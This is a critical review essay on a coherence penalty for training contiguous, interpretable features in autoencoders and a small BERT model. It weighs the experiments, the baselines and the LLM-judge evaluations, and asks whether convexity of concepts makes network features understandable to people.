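Gaukstad and colleagues describe this solution as the sparsest coherent one, and a rough calculation supports this. Suppose every feature covers an arc of 120 degrees. If the digits share one circle, each image activates a third of the features. If each feature responds to only one digit, an image activates a third of the features for its own digit and none of the others, or about 17 per cent of all features. The measured share was 17.8 per cent. Merged and separated circles can be about equally coherent, so COH differs little between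 them, but the L1 penalty is lower for separated circles because fewer features are active.

On this account, the two penalties have different effects. L1 alone reduced the number of active features, but ε was higher than in the plain network in all three experiments. COH kept ε low but did not determine the arrangement when used alone. With both penalties, the standard deviation of the tuned share fell from 26.7 to 0.9 percentage points.

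The experiment does not fully separate the effects of L1 and COH, however, because the combination used an L1 weight of 0.02, which is 20 times the weight in the L1-only runs and twice the largest weight in the sweep. With L1 alone, average purity was still rising at the end of the sweep, from 0.35 at a weight of 0.005 to 0.54 at 0.01, so a larger weight might have separated the digits further without COH. L1 alone seems less likely to have matched the combination's angular tuning, since its mean resultant length was only 0.46 at 0.01, compared with 0.85 for the combination. A run with L1 alone at 0.02 would show how much COH adds.

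(Average purity is the safer comparison here. For L1 at a weight of 0.001, it is 0.37 in both the sweep and the ten runs, but the reported share of pure features is 31 per cent in one and 8.8 per cent in the other, which suggests different cut-offs.)

The combination also raised the reconstruction error from 0.009 to 0.014. The strong L1 penalty probably caused most of this increase, because L1 alone, at half the weight, had an error of 0.012, while COH alone reconstructed the digits as well as the plain network did.

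### The choice of data, scores and baselines

These experiments are a good test of whether COH can produce tuned features, because the true angle of every image is known. They are a weaker test of whether tuned features are the best ones, because the scores favour the kind of feature that COH trains for. The images also vary in handwriting, and a feature that responded to thick strokes at every orientation would be easy to describe and could occupy one connected region of the data, but its mean resultant length would be about 0. The two broad features 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ together specify the angle exactly, yet each scores 0.5 and narrowly misses the cut-off.

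When the shape of the data is known, another option is to build it into the network. van Hulst and colleagues did this for rotated digits with an autoencoder that encodes each image as two ordinary numbers for style and one position on a circle. In one version they also tied that position to 30 evenly spaced target angles. A single coordinate then replaces a whole set of tuned features, but someone has to know beforehand that the data contain a circle. COH found the circle without that knowledge, an advantage that the comparison with plain and L1 networks doesn't show.

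The most important missing baseline is a modern sparse autoencoder, which usually has a single-layer encoder and more features than its input has dimensions. The networks here have 256 features for 784-pixel images, with five layers each in the encoder and decoder. The depth may put L1 at a disadvantage. On a circle centred at the origin, a single-layer ReLU feature can respond to only one arc, whereas a five-layer encoder can produce a feature that responds to any collection of arcs.

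Shallow networks with an L1 penalty sometimes produce localized features without COH. Michaud and colleagues obtained a clean tiling of an ideal circle. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth obtained a noisier tiling from rotations of a single image, using a one-layer encoder and decoder, 32 hidden neurons and a small L1 penalty. They chose their settings to give roughly localized fields, and with only one image there was no variation in handwriting to represent. Their result therefore doesn't show that L1 would match COH on Gaukstad and colleagues' digits, but it does mean the poor results for L1 may not carry over to other architectures.

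A direct comparison would require training one SAE with COH and one without on the same data, and scoring both the same way. The mixtures of known manifolds that Bhalla and colleagues built would suit this, since ordinary TopK SAEs already capture, shatter or dilute the manifolds depending on *K*. The mixtures would also be a harder test than rotated digits. Two samples that match on one manifold may be far apart overall because they differ on the others, so COH would count a feature that follows that one manifold as scattered.

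## Evidence from word embeddings in a language model

Unlike rotated digits, words have no known shape to compare features with. Gaukstad and colleagues therefore tested whether the words that most strongly activate a feature in a small language model belong together. By two measures, about a third of the features passed with COH and almost none without it. But they did not compare COH with a sparsity penalty, which earlier researchers had already used to produce word features that people could recognize.

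### A table of 2,000 words

A language model first looks up each word in a table, the token embedding, which turns the word into a list of numbers. Later layers, called transformer blocks, combine the lists for all the words in a passage. Gaukstad and colleagues applied COH only to the table, in a small version of BERT with two transformer blocks. BERT learns by guessing hidden words from the words on either side.

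The training text was WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The table has 256 numbers for each of the text's 2,000 most frequent words, which gives a 2,000 × 256 activation matrix. Most language models split text into word fragments, but Gaukstad and colleagues used whole words to make the features easier to judge.

The experiment compared three versions of the model, each trained five times with 15 per cent of the words hidden. The first, signed version allows negative numbers in the embedding table. The second uses softplus to keep every number positive. The third adds COH to softplus, including the local sampling that makes the network less likely to push clusters apart.

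| Version | Hidden words guessed correctly | Coherence score (lower is more coherent) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 52.9% | not applicable |
| Softplus | 53.3% | 0.50 |
| Softplus with COH | 52.4% | 0.21 |

Gaukstad and colleagues call the effect on performance negligible. The drop of 0.9 percentage points from softplus to COH is larger than the variation between runs, so it is probably real. But it amounts to about one more mistake per hundred hidden words. COH also roughly doubled the training time.

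The coherence score is worse than the autoencoders' 0.14 to 0.16, and even at those scores the interleaving theorem was too weak to guarantee a matching loop. The evidence here therefore comes from the words themselves.

A lookup table also lacks the continuous encoder and the reconstruction error that helped tie the autoencoders' features to their inputs. Training can set each word's row independently of the others. Only the task of guessing hidden words favors placing "mother" near "father", so COH might have produced tidy groups of unrelated words.

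### Overlap with the signed model

To check for this, Gaukstad and colleagues used the signed model's word arrangement as a reference. For each feature, they took the 20 words with the highest activations and searched the signed embedding for the word whose 20 nearest neighbours best matched them. The overlap is the share of the 20 words that appear in both lists.

| Measure, averaged over five runs | Softplus | Softplus with COH |
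|---|---|---|
| Mean overlap | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Features with overlap above one half | 1.0 of 256 | 77.4 of 256 |
| Features that Claude judged interpretable | 0 of 256 | 87.6 of 256 |

An overlap of 0.45 means that nine of the 20 words match. A random list would score about 0.14, because the search picks the best match among 2,000 neighbourhoods, and that match usually shares two or three words with the list. The softplus features are therefore only slightly better than random lists.

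The overlap score favours COH because it measures whether a feature's words lie close together, which is what COH trains for. A feature defined as closeness to the word "river" in the signed model could score 1 without further training. A feature for red things, such as blood, tomatoes and fire engines, would be easy to describe but score poorly if those words lay far apart.

But COH had no influence on the signed model, so the score isn't circular. If COH had grouped unrelated words, its groups would not have matched the signed model's neighbourhoods. The result is good evidence that the features follow an arrangement of words that exists without COH.

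The score can also be too strict. Suppose a category contains 70 words, all about equally similar, and a feature's top 20 words are a random selection from them. The best-matching neighbourhood would typically contain nine or ten of these 20, so the feature would usually miss the cut-off of one half even though all its top words belong to one category.

It is also unclear what would count as a good score. Gaukstad and colleagues do not report how much the neighbourhoods overlap between two signed models trained from different starting points. The neighbourhoods would not be identical, and the overlap would indicate how high a feature could realistically score.

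### The features that Claude accepted

The other measure doesn't depend on distances. Gaukstad and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, the top ten words for each feature and asked whether all ten shared a category. In the first run, Claude accepted 81 of the 256 COH features. Some examples are:

| Claude's label | Top ten words |
|---|---|
| Family / kinship | husband, brother, sister, marriage, daughter, birth, son, mother, wife, family |
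| Units of measurement | %, inches, metres, feet, mi, °, km, percent, cm, hundred |
| Hedging adverbs | possibly, mainly, particularly, mostly, relatively, slightly, probably, especially, usually, perhaps |
| Years | 2009, 2014, 2008, 2010, 2007, 2013, 2011, 2012, 2015, 2004 |

Claude accepted no softplus features, although some came close. The top words for one of these were "scotland", "moving", "australia", "wales", "cardiff", "ireland", "virginia", "located", "india" and "pennsylvania". Eight of the words are places, and the other two often occur in sentences about places.

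The all-or-nothing rule may exaggerate the difference between the two versions. If each word independently had a 90 per cent chance of fitting its feature's category, all ten would fit for 35 per cent of features, but with a 60 per cent chance, all ten would fit for only 0.6 per cent. The softplus features could therefore score zero, against 34 per cent for the other version, because they have more stray words and not because they are meaningless.

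Claude's standard was also uneven. It accepted "hundred" as a unit of measurement and "marriage" and "birth" as kinship. It labelled one feature "two-digit numbers" although the top ten included 8. Another feature, labelled "life-event verbs", included "constructed" and "issued". These words are all past-tense verbs, but the label is more specific than that. Mixing the two models' features in random order would have helped ensure that Claude judged both by the same standard, but Gaukstad and colleagues do not report doing this.

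They say that the judge's numbers should be treated with caution, and that a looser count would have accepted nearly all the COH features. They report similar totals for the two measures but don't say whether the same features pass both. They never expected every feature to be interpretable, because the model uses some of them to merge concepts.

### Many features for the same category

The 81 accepted features fall into about two dozen categories if features for the same kind of word count as one. Eleven are for numbers, eight for years, 21 for past-tense or past-participle verbs of action, and five for verbs of speech and thought, nearly all in the past tense. These four groups make up more than half the list.

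COH encourages this repetition. A word's variance is low if the features active for it resemble one another, so a word like "1997" should activate several features that respond to similar sets of words. Gaukstad and colleagues also show that features whose columns are close together tend to share top words. This is partly automatic, because nearby columns have similar values for every word.

Tiling a manifold requires many features, so repetition is not necessarily a fault. Some of the year features look like overlapping tiles on a timeline. The one in the table covers every year from 2007 to 2015, plus 2004. Another has all seven years from 2000 to 2006 among its top ten, and a third has eight years from the 1990s. But the top ten for a fourth range from 1960 to 2016 with large gaps. Claude labels all of these features "Years", which doesn't distinguish a tile from a loose selection.

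The receptive field of one number feature may even be in two pieces. The feature's top words are 400, 200, 16, 150, 100, 26, 23, 300, 24 and 19, so half are between 16 and 26 and half are between 100 and 400. The field could still be connected, because the model may place these numbers close together for reasons unrelated to their size. Linking each word to its nearest neighbours in the signed model would show whether it is, but neither reported measure does this.

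### What counts as a region of words

The meaning of a contiguous region is less clear for words than for rotated digits. There is always another angle between any two angles, but a vocabulary is a finite list, so no word has to lie between "mother" and "father".

*Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests whether a language model's token embeddings look like points sampled from a manifold. For a given token, the test counts how many others lie within a distance *r*. On a manifold of dimension *d*, this count grows roughly in proportion to *r*ᵈ, so its logarithm plotted against log *r* is close to a straight line with slope *d*. A sharp change in slope means that the token's surroundings are either strongly curved or not a manifold.

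Robinson and colleagues found significant changes of this kind in all four models they tested, GPT-2 and three models with about seven billion parameters each. The estimated dimension also varied from token to token. It was about 53 near the symbol "#" in GPT-2, so even a regular neighbourhood need not be low-dimensional. Many of the irregular tokens were word fragments. The miniature BERT has no word fragments, so its table may be more regular. It is still safer to treat a region of words as a group of near neighbours than as a patch on a smooth surface.

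### Earlier sparse embeddings and their human tests

The softplus version shows that non-negative activations alone were not enough to produce interpretable features. It does not show that COH is needed, because researchers had been combining non-negative activations with sparsity since at least 2012, when Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell introduced non-negative sparse embeddings computed from counts of how often words occur together.

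They tested their features with word intrusion, a task that Chang and colleagues invented in 2009 for topic models, which sort documents by theme. A person sees a few of the words that activate a feature most strongly, plus one that doesn't activate it, and has to pick out this intruder. The task is easy if the feature has a clear meaning. The person doesn't need to name the category, and the answer is either right or wrong.

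The largest improvement came from Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*. They started with two widely used sets of word embeddings, GloVe and word2vec, in which similar words are close together but individual features mean little. Gaukstad and colleagues describe the same mismatch in language models. SPINE is an autoencoder that rewrites each word's 300 numbers as 1,000 features between 0 and 1. Its loss has two sparsity terms besides the reconstruction error:

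- One penalizes a feature if its average activation over all words exceeds 0.15. The penalty is the square of the excess.
- The other adds *z*(1 − *z*) for each activation *z*. It is zero when *z* is 0 or 1 and largest at ½, so it pushes features to be clearly on or off.

Subramanian and colleagues use an example to explain why they preferred these terms to an L1 penalty. Suppose there are two features and each word activates exactly one of them. The L1 penalty is the same whether one feature is active for every word or each is active for half. SPINE's first term is 0.72 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, so it favours dividing the words between the features. But like other sparsity penalties, it doesn't depend on which words activate a feature.

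For the human test, Subramanian and colleagues chose 300 features from each embedding. For each feature, they took the top four words and added an intruder, a word that ranked in the bottom half for that feature but in the top tenth for another. Three paid workers tried to pick out the intruder in each set, and the majority answer counted. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

| Starting embedding | Original features | Sparse coding with an L1 penalty | SPINE |
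|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |

All three workers agreed on 47 to 48 per cent of the questions about SPINE's features, compared with 18 to 22 per cent for the original features. The loss of performance was modest. SPINE's features did better than the originals on six of seven language tasks with GloVe, but on only three with word2vec.

SPINE is strong evidence that word features can become recognizable without a distance penalty. The starting embeddings probably helped, because they already placed similar words close together and the autoencoder had to reconstruct them. The poor results for sparse coding also show that the choice of method matters, so adding an ordinary L1 penalty to the miniature BERT might not be a fair test of sparsity.

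SPINE's percentages are not directly comparable with COH's, because picking out one intruder is easier than finding a category that fits ten words, and because SPINE used 15,000 words and embeddings trained on billions of words of text. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same embedding and give both sets of features to the same judges. SPINE would still be a reasonable baseline, since in *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) it did about as well on word intrusion as a newer sparse method that had nearly five times as many features.

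### Claude in place of human raters

Gaukstad and colleagues write in their plain-language summary that coherence makes the features easier for people to understand. However, the only people who took part in the test were the researchers who examined the lists. Human raters are expensive, and *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) reports that topic-model researchers also rarely use them.

A language model can be a good substitute for human raters if the task has a right answer. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) gave people and several language models an intrusion test, using short passages of text and 56 features from sparse autoencoders. Across the features, Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of the human raters, who were the researchers themselves.

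That supports using a model as a judge, but Gaukstad and colleagues asked Claude whether ten words share a category, rather than which word is an intruder. A judge can always find a category broad enough to fit all ten words, and there is no intruder to reveal the mistake. An intrusion test would also give partial credit. For the softplus feature with the near miss, the top four words are "scotland", "moving", "australia" and "wales", so a rater might choose "moving" instead of the intruder. Such a feature would probably score between chance and a perfect result on an intrusion test, but it scores zero under Claude's rule.

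Paulo and Belrose also tried a score that takes less compute, based on whether the passages that activate a feature lie close together in another model's embedding. Its correlation with human scores was only 0.48. They suspect that the small model's embeddings gave too little weight to the word that activated the feature. The overlap score does not have that problem, because each sample is a single word. Still, the result shows that closeness and human judgment can differ, so the overlap score needs its own comparison with human judgments.

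Topic-model research shows what can go wrong without human evaluation. Its standard automatic score, also called coherence, measures how often a topic's top words occur together in a large collection of text. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) examined 40 papers on neural topic models, all of which claimed more coherent topics, and found that none had used systematic human evaluation. When Hoyle and colleagues compared one older and two neural models, the automatic score showed a winner in cases where human ratings did not. They suggest that a score may stop reflecting human judgment once researchers optimize for it, which is also a risk for the overlap score.

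Hoyle and colleagues also excluded models with highly redundant topics before the human test, including any in which two topics shared one of their top five words. The COH embedding would fail that rule because two of its year features share 1993 and 1986 in their top five words. The rule would be too strict for a tiling, where neighbouring features are meant to share words, but a count of interpretable features should at least come with a count of distinct categories.

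### Context, scale and cause

The embedding table has one row for "bank", whether the article is about rivers or money. Language models resolve such ambiguities in later layers, where sparse autoencoders are usually applied and each sample is a word in context. A feature in these layers may depend on topic, grammar or position in the text, and many more features may be needed to cover the possibilities. Gaukstad and colleagues propose studying several layers at once, and larger networks and data sets, in future work.

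They also did not test whether the model uses the features as Claude's labels suggest. A simple experiment would be to switch off one of the year features and measure whether the model gets worse at guessing hidden years but not other words. Because eight features respond to years, switching off one might have little effect, so the experiment should also include switching off all eight together. Gurnee and colleagues ran this kind of test for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

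As of early December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication or extension of COH, and there seems to be no public code. The evidence that COH makes word features interpretable therefore comes from one group's experiment with one small model and one collection of text.

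## Does contiguity make a feature understandable?

Gaukstad and colleagues expect coherent features to be easier for people to understand, but their word experiment used a language model rather than people to judge this. A more general argument is based on Peter Gärdenfors's theory that natural concepts are convex. Categories that people use do form fairly convex regions inside neural networks, and people tend to see a common theme in a feature's top images if a vision model rates those images as similar. But contiguity doesn't guarantee that a feature matches any concept, and scattered features can also be easy to name.

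### Concepts as regions

In Gärdenfors's theory, people compare things in a conceptual space, where a shorter distance means greater similarity. *Cognitive Metaphysics* gives the example of sounds, which lie in a space with two dimensions, pitch and loudness. Dimensions that belong together form a domain, such as colour or shape. "Red" is a region of the colour domain, and if two shades are red, so is every shade between them.

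Convexity would make concepts easier to learn, because a few examples would settle many other cases. It would also help two people with slightly different experience agree on what a word covers. Balkenius and Gärdenfors (2016), in *Spaces in the Brain*, report that convexity holds remarkably often for categories such as colours, tastes and vowels, though they admit it may seem a strong assumption. These categories are all close to perception, so they are weaker evidence about abstract concepts.

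Another argument starts from prototypes. People judge some members of a category to be more typical than others. Robins, for example, seem more typical birds than penguins (*The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning*). If people assign each thing to the nearest prototype, the resulting categories must be convex. The points closer to one prototype than to another form a half-space, which is convex. A category is the intersection of the half-spaces obtained by comparing its prototype with each of the others, and any intersection of convex sets is convex.

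The same proof applies to arbitrary prototypes. Twenty random points in a network's representation of photographs also divide it into 20 convex regions, most of which would probably match no concept we have a name for. Gärdenfors claims that natural concepts are convex. The case for training contiguous features depends on the converse, that a single region is likely to be a concept, which his arguments don't establish.

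### Convexity inside networks

Tětková and colleagues tested whether the classes that a network recognizes form convex regions in its layers. Their graph convexity score follows the manifold:

1. Record a layer's activations for every input, so that each input is a point.
2. Link each point to its ten nearest neighbours.
3. Pick two points that the network assigns to the same class, and find the shortest path between them along the links.
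4. Calculate the share of the points along the way that belong to the class. Two directly linked points score 1, and two points with no path between them score 0.
5. Average over many pairs and all classes.

For example, a path from one cat to another that passes through three cats and a dog scores 0.75. A second score takes ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between two activations, feeds them through the rest of the network and counts how many the network still classifies as cats.

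The tests covered five kinds of data. If the labels are random, the graph score is roughly one divided by the number of classes.

| Data | Classes | Graph score with random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 | 0.13% |
| Wrist movements | 4 | 25.05% |
| Spoken digits | 10 | 9.15% |
| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 5.13% |
| Blood cells | 8 | 12.74% |

The real scores were well above these baselines in every case, even though the networks had learned from unlabeled data. Tětková and colleagues trained a single linear layer on top of the networks to get classes from them. Fine-tuning the whole network on the labels generally raised convexity further. For blood cells, the graph score levelled off at 78.4 per cent before fine-tuning and 98.9 per cent after.

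Random labels are an easy baseline to beat because they scatter each class over the whole data set. Almost any compact grouping would do better, including the regions around 20 random points. People had also already named the classes, and each class is a region of a whole layer, which may not match any single feature.

Tětková and colleagues also found that the more convex a class was before fine-tuning, the more of its members the network recognized afterwards. The correlations are 0.22 for the graph score and 0.24 for the straight-line score, so convexity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation, though the researchers describe the association as strong.

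Jensen (2025), in *Peeking inside AI brains*, an article from the researchers' university, quotes Tětková's view that properties like convexity bring machines closer to thinking in ways people can comprehend. A follow-up study, *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2024), came closer to testing this. It used 4.7 million answers from people who picked the odd one out of three photographs. A network's odd one out is the photograph left over after pairing the two with the most similar activations. Random choices would match the human answer a third of the time, and people agree with one another 67 per cent of the time.

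Dorszewski and colleagues compared this match with the graph convexity of 27 broad object categories in each layer of six vision models, before and after fine-tuning. In the first half of the layers, the two measures correlated at 0.91. In the second half, the correlation was 0.4 for the original models and −0.54 for the fine-tuned ones. The 0.91 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures rise with depth in those layers and would correlate even if neither affected the other.

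A better test is to change one measure and see whether the other changes too. Fine-tuning raised convexity in the last layer of all six models, by 27 percentage points on average. The match with human answers rose by up to 10 points in some models and fell by up to 7 in others, with an average change of 0.6. When Dorszewski and colleagues transformed the last layer to fit the human answers, convexity rose by 3.1 points on average in the original models but fell by 2.5 in the fine-tuned ones. More convex categories therefore don't reliably come with more human-like similarities.

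### Similar top inputs and human judgment

Researchers often check whether the inputs that activate a single feature most strongly resemble one another. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) define an interpretability index as the average similarity of the five images that activate a feature most strongly. They measure similarity with LPIPS, which compares two images by the activations they produce in an image classifier.

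Klindt and colleagues checked this approach against people using data from an earlier experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that activated it least, then guessed which of two new images also activated it strongly. This is a demanding test of understanding because participants have to predict the neuron's response. Klindt and colleagues replaced the participant with a simple rule that picks the new image most similar to any of the nine top images.

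In the early layers of the image classifier ResNet50, the rule predicted people's choices with an area under the curve of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did worse in later layers, where neurons tend to respond to objects more than to colours and textures. This check tested the rule rather than the index, so it supports the index only indirectly.

Klindt and colleagues report that neurons with a higher index are more localized on the manifold of images. This is almost guaranteed, because they calculated both the index and the positions on their map from LPIPS similarities between top images. How localized a neuron looks also depends heavily on the measure of similarity. Colour largely determined an image's position on the map, and category mattered less, so a neuron that responds to orange things could look compact while one that responds to cars looked scattered.

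The largest human study of the idea is by Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. Their Monosemanticity Score is an average similarity over all pairs of different images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the feature:

score = Σ *a*ₙ*a*ₘ*s*ₙₘ / Σ *a*ₙ*a*ₘ

Here *a*ₙ is the feature's activation on image *n*, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *s*ₙₘ is the similarity of images *n* and *m*, measured with the vision model DINOv2. (The published formula divides by the number of pairs instead, but sparse features could not reach the scores near 1 that the paper reports if it were used.) Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on two images of koalas and one of a truck. The koala images have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the truck image. The feature's score is 0.37. If its activation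 on the truck image were only 0.2, the score would be 0.67.

This score is closely related to the feature variance in COH. With many images, one minus the score is almost exactly the weighted variance of the images' DINOv2 embeddings, each rescaled to length 1. COH differs mainly in squaring the activations and measuring distance within the network's own representation. The study by Pach and colleagues therefore provides some of the most relevant human evidence on localized features.

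Participants saw two grids, each with the 16 images that most activated one feature, and chose the grid that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Seventy-one people answered 1,000 questions, with three answers to each, and the majority answer was used. The majority chose the feature with the higher score 79 per cent of the time. This figure was 55.7 per cent, barely above chance, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93.5 per cent when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

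The score clearly tracks what people see as similar. But participants were asked about similarity, so their answers mainly show that images DINOv2 represents as similar also look similar to people. They didn't have to name the feature or predict its response to a new image. People would probably see the top images of a feature for round things, such as a coin, a wheel and a pizza, as less alike than those of a feature for koalas, although both features are easy to describe.

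The score has since become a measure of interpretability in its own right. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, use it as their main one, alongside purity, the share of a feature's response that falls on its most common class of photograph. They trained TopK SAEs on three vision models, with and without an L1 penalty on activations that miss the TopK cut. These are the results for ImageNet photographs with *K* = 32:

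| Vision model | Score, without → with penalty | Purity, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.29 → 0.36 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.59 → 0.59 | 0.36 → 0.38 |
| ViT | 0.35 → 0.47 | 0.42 → 0.55 |

The penalty improved both measures in every model (for SigLIP2, the score rose from 0.586 to 0.594), so a sparsity penalty can make a feature's inputs more alike even without a term for distance. SigLIP2 has the most similar images per feature, but ViT has the purest features, perhaps because it learned from labeled photographs. Which model looks more interpretable therefore depends on whether we measure how similar a feature's images are or how consistently they belong to one named class.

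### The last digit of a year

Some features are easy to name because they ignore most similarities between inputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues found features for a year's last digit alongside features for its decade. A feature for the digit 3 responds to 1983, 1993 and 2003 but to none of the years between. Its receptive field on a timeline is therefore a set of isolated points, yet "years ending in 3" describes it clearly.

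Such features appear in more than one model. *Successor Heads* (2023) analyses how language models handle numbers by using SAEs to find "mod 10" features, which depend on a number's remainder after division by ten.

The best reply is that we should judge contiguity on the circle of last digits, where 9 is next to 0, rather than on the timeline. The feature, years ending in 3, covers one point of that circle. This reply has some support inside the model, because Llama's years lie on a helix. Suppose that one turn of the helix takes exactly ten years, so years with the same last digit lie directly above one another. If each turn rises by less than 0.62 times the helix's radius, the nearest neighbours of 1993 are 1983 and 2003, and the feature is contiguous because a chain of neighbours joins all the years ending in 3. If the helix is steeper, the nearest neighbours are 1992 and 1994, and the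 feature is scattered.

Someone could find out whether the feature "years ending in 3" is contiguous by measuring the helix. But the feature is equally easy to understand whether the helix is steep or shallow.

COH may not distinguish the two kinds of year feature. Suppose a network describes the 120 years from 1900 to 2019 with twelve features for the decade and ten for the last digit, and each year activates one of each with strength 1. Only the decade features are contiguous on the timeline, but in the activation matrix both kinds group years that share one property and differ in the other. After rescaling, a decade feature has a variance of 0.249 and a last-digit feature 0.254. Both are above COH's threshold of 0.1, so COH would penalize them about equally.

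Grid cells are a similar case, because each cell's firing fields look scattered in a room but are contiguous on a torus. The evidence for the torus is much stronger than in the previous case, since it comes from the joint activity of groups of cells.

### Either-or concepts and relations

A bus company may offer free travel to anyone under 16 or over 65. This rule is easy to understand, but it covers two separate age ranges. Tětková and colleagues point out that combining two convex regions with "and" always gives a convex region, while combining them with "or" may not.

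A defender of contiguity can answer that the rule combines two concepts, and that a network should represent it with one feature for children and another for older people. Gärdenfors's claim covers only natural concepts. Tětková and colleagues, quoting the philosopher Corina Strößner, describe these as concepts that many languages have words for and that people learn without much instruction. The answer is reasonable, but it narrows the claim by making contiguity a sign that a concept is basic, and people also understand many concepts that are not basic.

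The rule also covers two separate groups, like a polysemantic feature that responds to cats and cars. The difference is that both age groups get a free ticket. A network that predicts fares might move the two groups together in a later layer, where a single feature could cover both. Their connection can therefore appear in the network's geometry, even though it isn't visible on the line of ages.

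A relation such as "taller than" can be treated as a region in a space of pairs of people, but not in a space of individual people, because the same person is taller than some and shorter than others. If one axis is the first person's height and the other is the second person's, "taller than" is the convex region on one side of the diagonal.

But many relations are contiguous in this space without being localized. For example, a feature might be active when a line of text has fewer than five characters left before the width limit. If we plot character count against line width, the feature's receptive field is a narrow diagonal strip running from the smallest widths to the largest. The strip is contiguous, but inputs at its two ends are about as far apart as any in the data. A loss that penalizes variance would favour splitting the strip into many short pieces, each covering one range of line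 widths, even though the description "nearly out of room" fits the whole strip and not any single piece.

### Regions without a name

By contrast, the character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are contiguous but were hard to identify from examples. There is no ordinary word for the 35th to 55th characters of a line, and nothing in the text marks where that range begins.

A single tile arguably doesn't need a name of its own, because the whole set of features represents "position in the line" and each feature stands for a range of values, much as the marks on a ruler do. This fits the view of Bhalla and colleagues that only the group carries geometric meaning, while a feature on its own may suggest a spurious one. But learning that a feature covers one piece of a manifold is little help to a person who doesn't yet know what the manifold represents.

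The reply also holds only if the manifold has a coordinate that people can describe, such as position in a line or the angle of a rotated digit. A patch in a layer that mixes topic, tone and grammar may have no such coordinate, but a feature that covers it would still be as contiguous as any other.

### Choosing the right geometry

Most of the replies so far involve moving from a space in which a feature looks scattered to one in which it does not, whether that is a circle of digits, a torus, a later layer or a space of pairs. Without some restriction on which spaces are allowed, no feature could count as scattered.

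For any feature, we can define the distance between two inputs as the difference between their activations. The inputs then lie along a line in order of activation, and the receptive field is the unbroken stretch at the upper end. Even a feature for teapots and bicycles is contiguous under this distance, so this kind of contiguity doesn't show that a feature is understandable. COH's distances are less arbitrary because they depend on all the features together, but they have a mild form of the same weakness, since sharing a feature brings two inputs closer.

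This can happen even with a standard choice of space. Tětková and colleagues prove that every class a network predicts is convex, in the straight-line sense, in its last layer. The network calculates a linear score for each class and picks the highest. The region where one class scores higher than another is a half-space, so the region where it scores higher than all the others is an intersection of half-spaces, which is convex. If we trained a network to recognize "teapot or bicycle" as one class, that class would be convex too. We therefore learn nothing about a class from a straight-line score of 100 per cent in the last layer.

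In the networks for wrist movements, the graph score stayed below 100 per cent in the last layer. Tětková and colleagues suggest that this is because the classes consist of several disconnected parts. Across all the data, the two scores had a correlation of 0.57, so a class can score well on one and poorly on the other.

The scores also respond differently to changes that don't affect the network's output. Suppose one layer shrinks an axis of its representation to a tenth of its length and the next layer compensates by multiplying it by ten. This doesn't affect straight-line convexity, because no invertible linear change does. The graph score, however, stays the same only under changes that preserve all distances or scale them all equally. Shrinking the time axis of a steep helix could therefore link 1993 to 2003 and make the scattered last-digit feature contiguous. On an ideal, continuous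 helix, the pieces would stay separate however flat it became, but with a finite sample of years, whether they connect depends on the scale of the axes.

The choice of geometry is substantive if it rests on evidence other than the feature in question and the feature could have turned out not to be contiguous in that geometry. The torus meets both conditions, because the same torus accounts for a whole module of grid cells and a cell could have had several patches on it. For the last-digit feature, the equivalent would be to first measure distances between years in Llama's own activations, without the SAE, and then check whether the feature's years are neighbours.

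Another way to restrict the choice is to fix a short list of domains in advance. Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues (2022), in *The Conceptual VAE*, built a version of Gärdenfors's theory into a network that learned from pictures of coloured shapes. The network had separate dimensions for colour, size, shape and position, and learned a bell-shaped region for each label on the relevant dimension. A small red circle at the top of a picture and a large red square at the bottom differ in size, shape and position but occupy the same part of the colour dimension.

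That network used the same four domains for every label, so nobody could add another to accommodate a label that didn't fit. But people chose the domains and, in the main version, labeled every picture in all four. COH has no predefined domains and measures distance over all the features at once, so "red" would look scattered unless the network gave colour more weight than everything else.

### What the network computes with

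Whether people can name a feature is also separate from whether the network relies on it. Pach and colleagues give an example where both are true. They found an SAE feature for pencils in the part of a model that processes images, then gave the model a blank white picture and asked for a short love poem. As they increased the feature's activation, the poem turned to the attributes of pencils and then to pencils alone.

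They also repeated the intervention with each of the first 1,000 features, asking the model to describe the white picture in one word. The similarity between that word and the feature's top images rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Random pairs of image and class name average 0.19, and correct pairs average 0.28. This is good evidence that the features' top images often indicate what the features can do. It does not show that localized features do more, because the average includes all 1,000 features regardless of their scores. Setting a feature to an extreme value may also affect the model differently from how the feature does on ordinary pictures.

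Bhalla and colleagues argue that when a manifold is curved, increasing one feature that covers a patch of it pushes the activation off the manifold, so steering with single features is often unreliable. Moving the activation along the manifold worked smoothly in Llama, so the model's computation in that case follows the curve, however an SAE divides it.

A feature can therefore pass a naming test and fail a test of whether the network uses it, or the reverse. The character-count features are hard to name but help explain where Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines. The small BERT model has eight features that represent years, and any one of them is easy to name but may be redundant.
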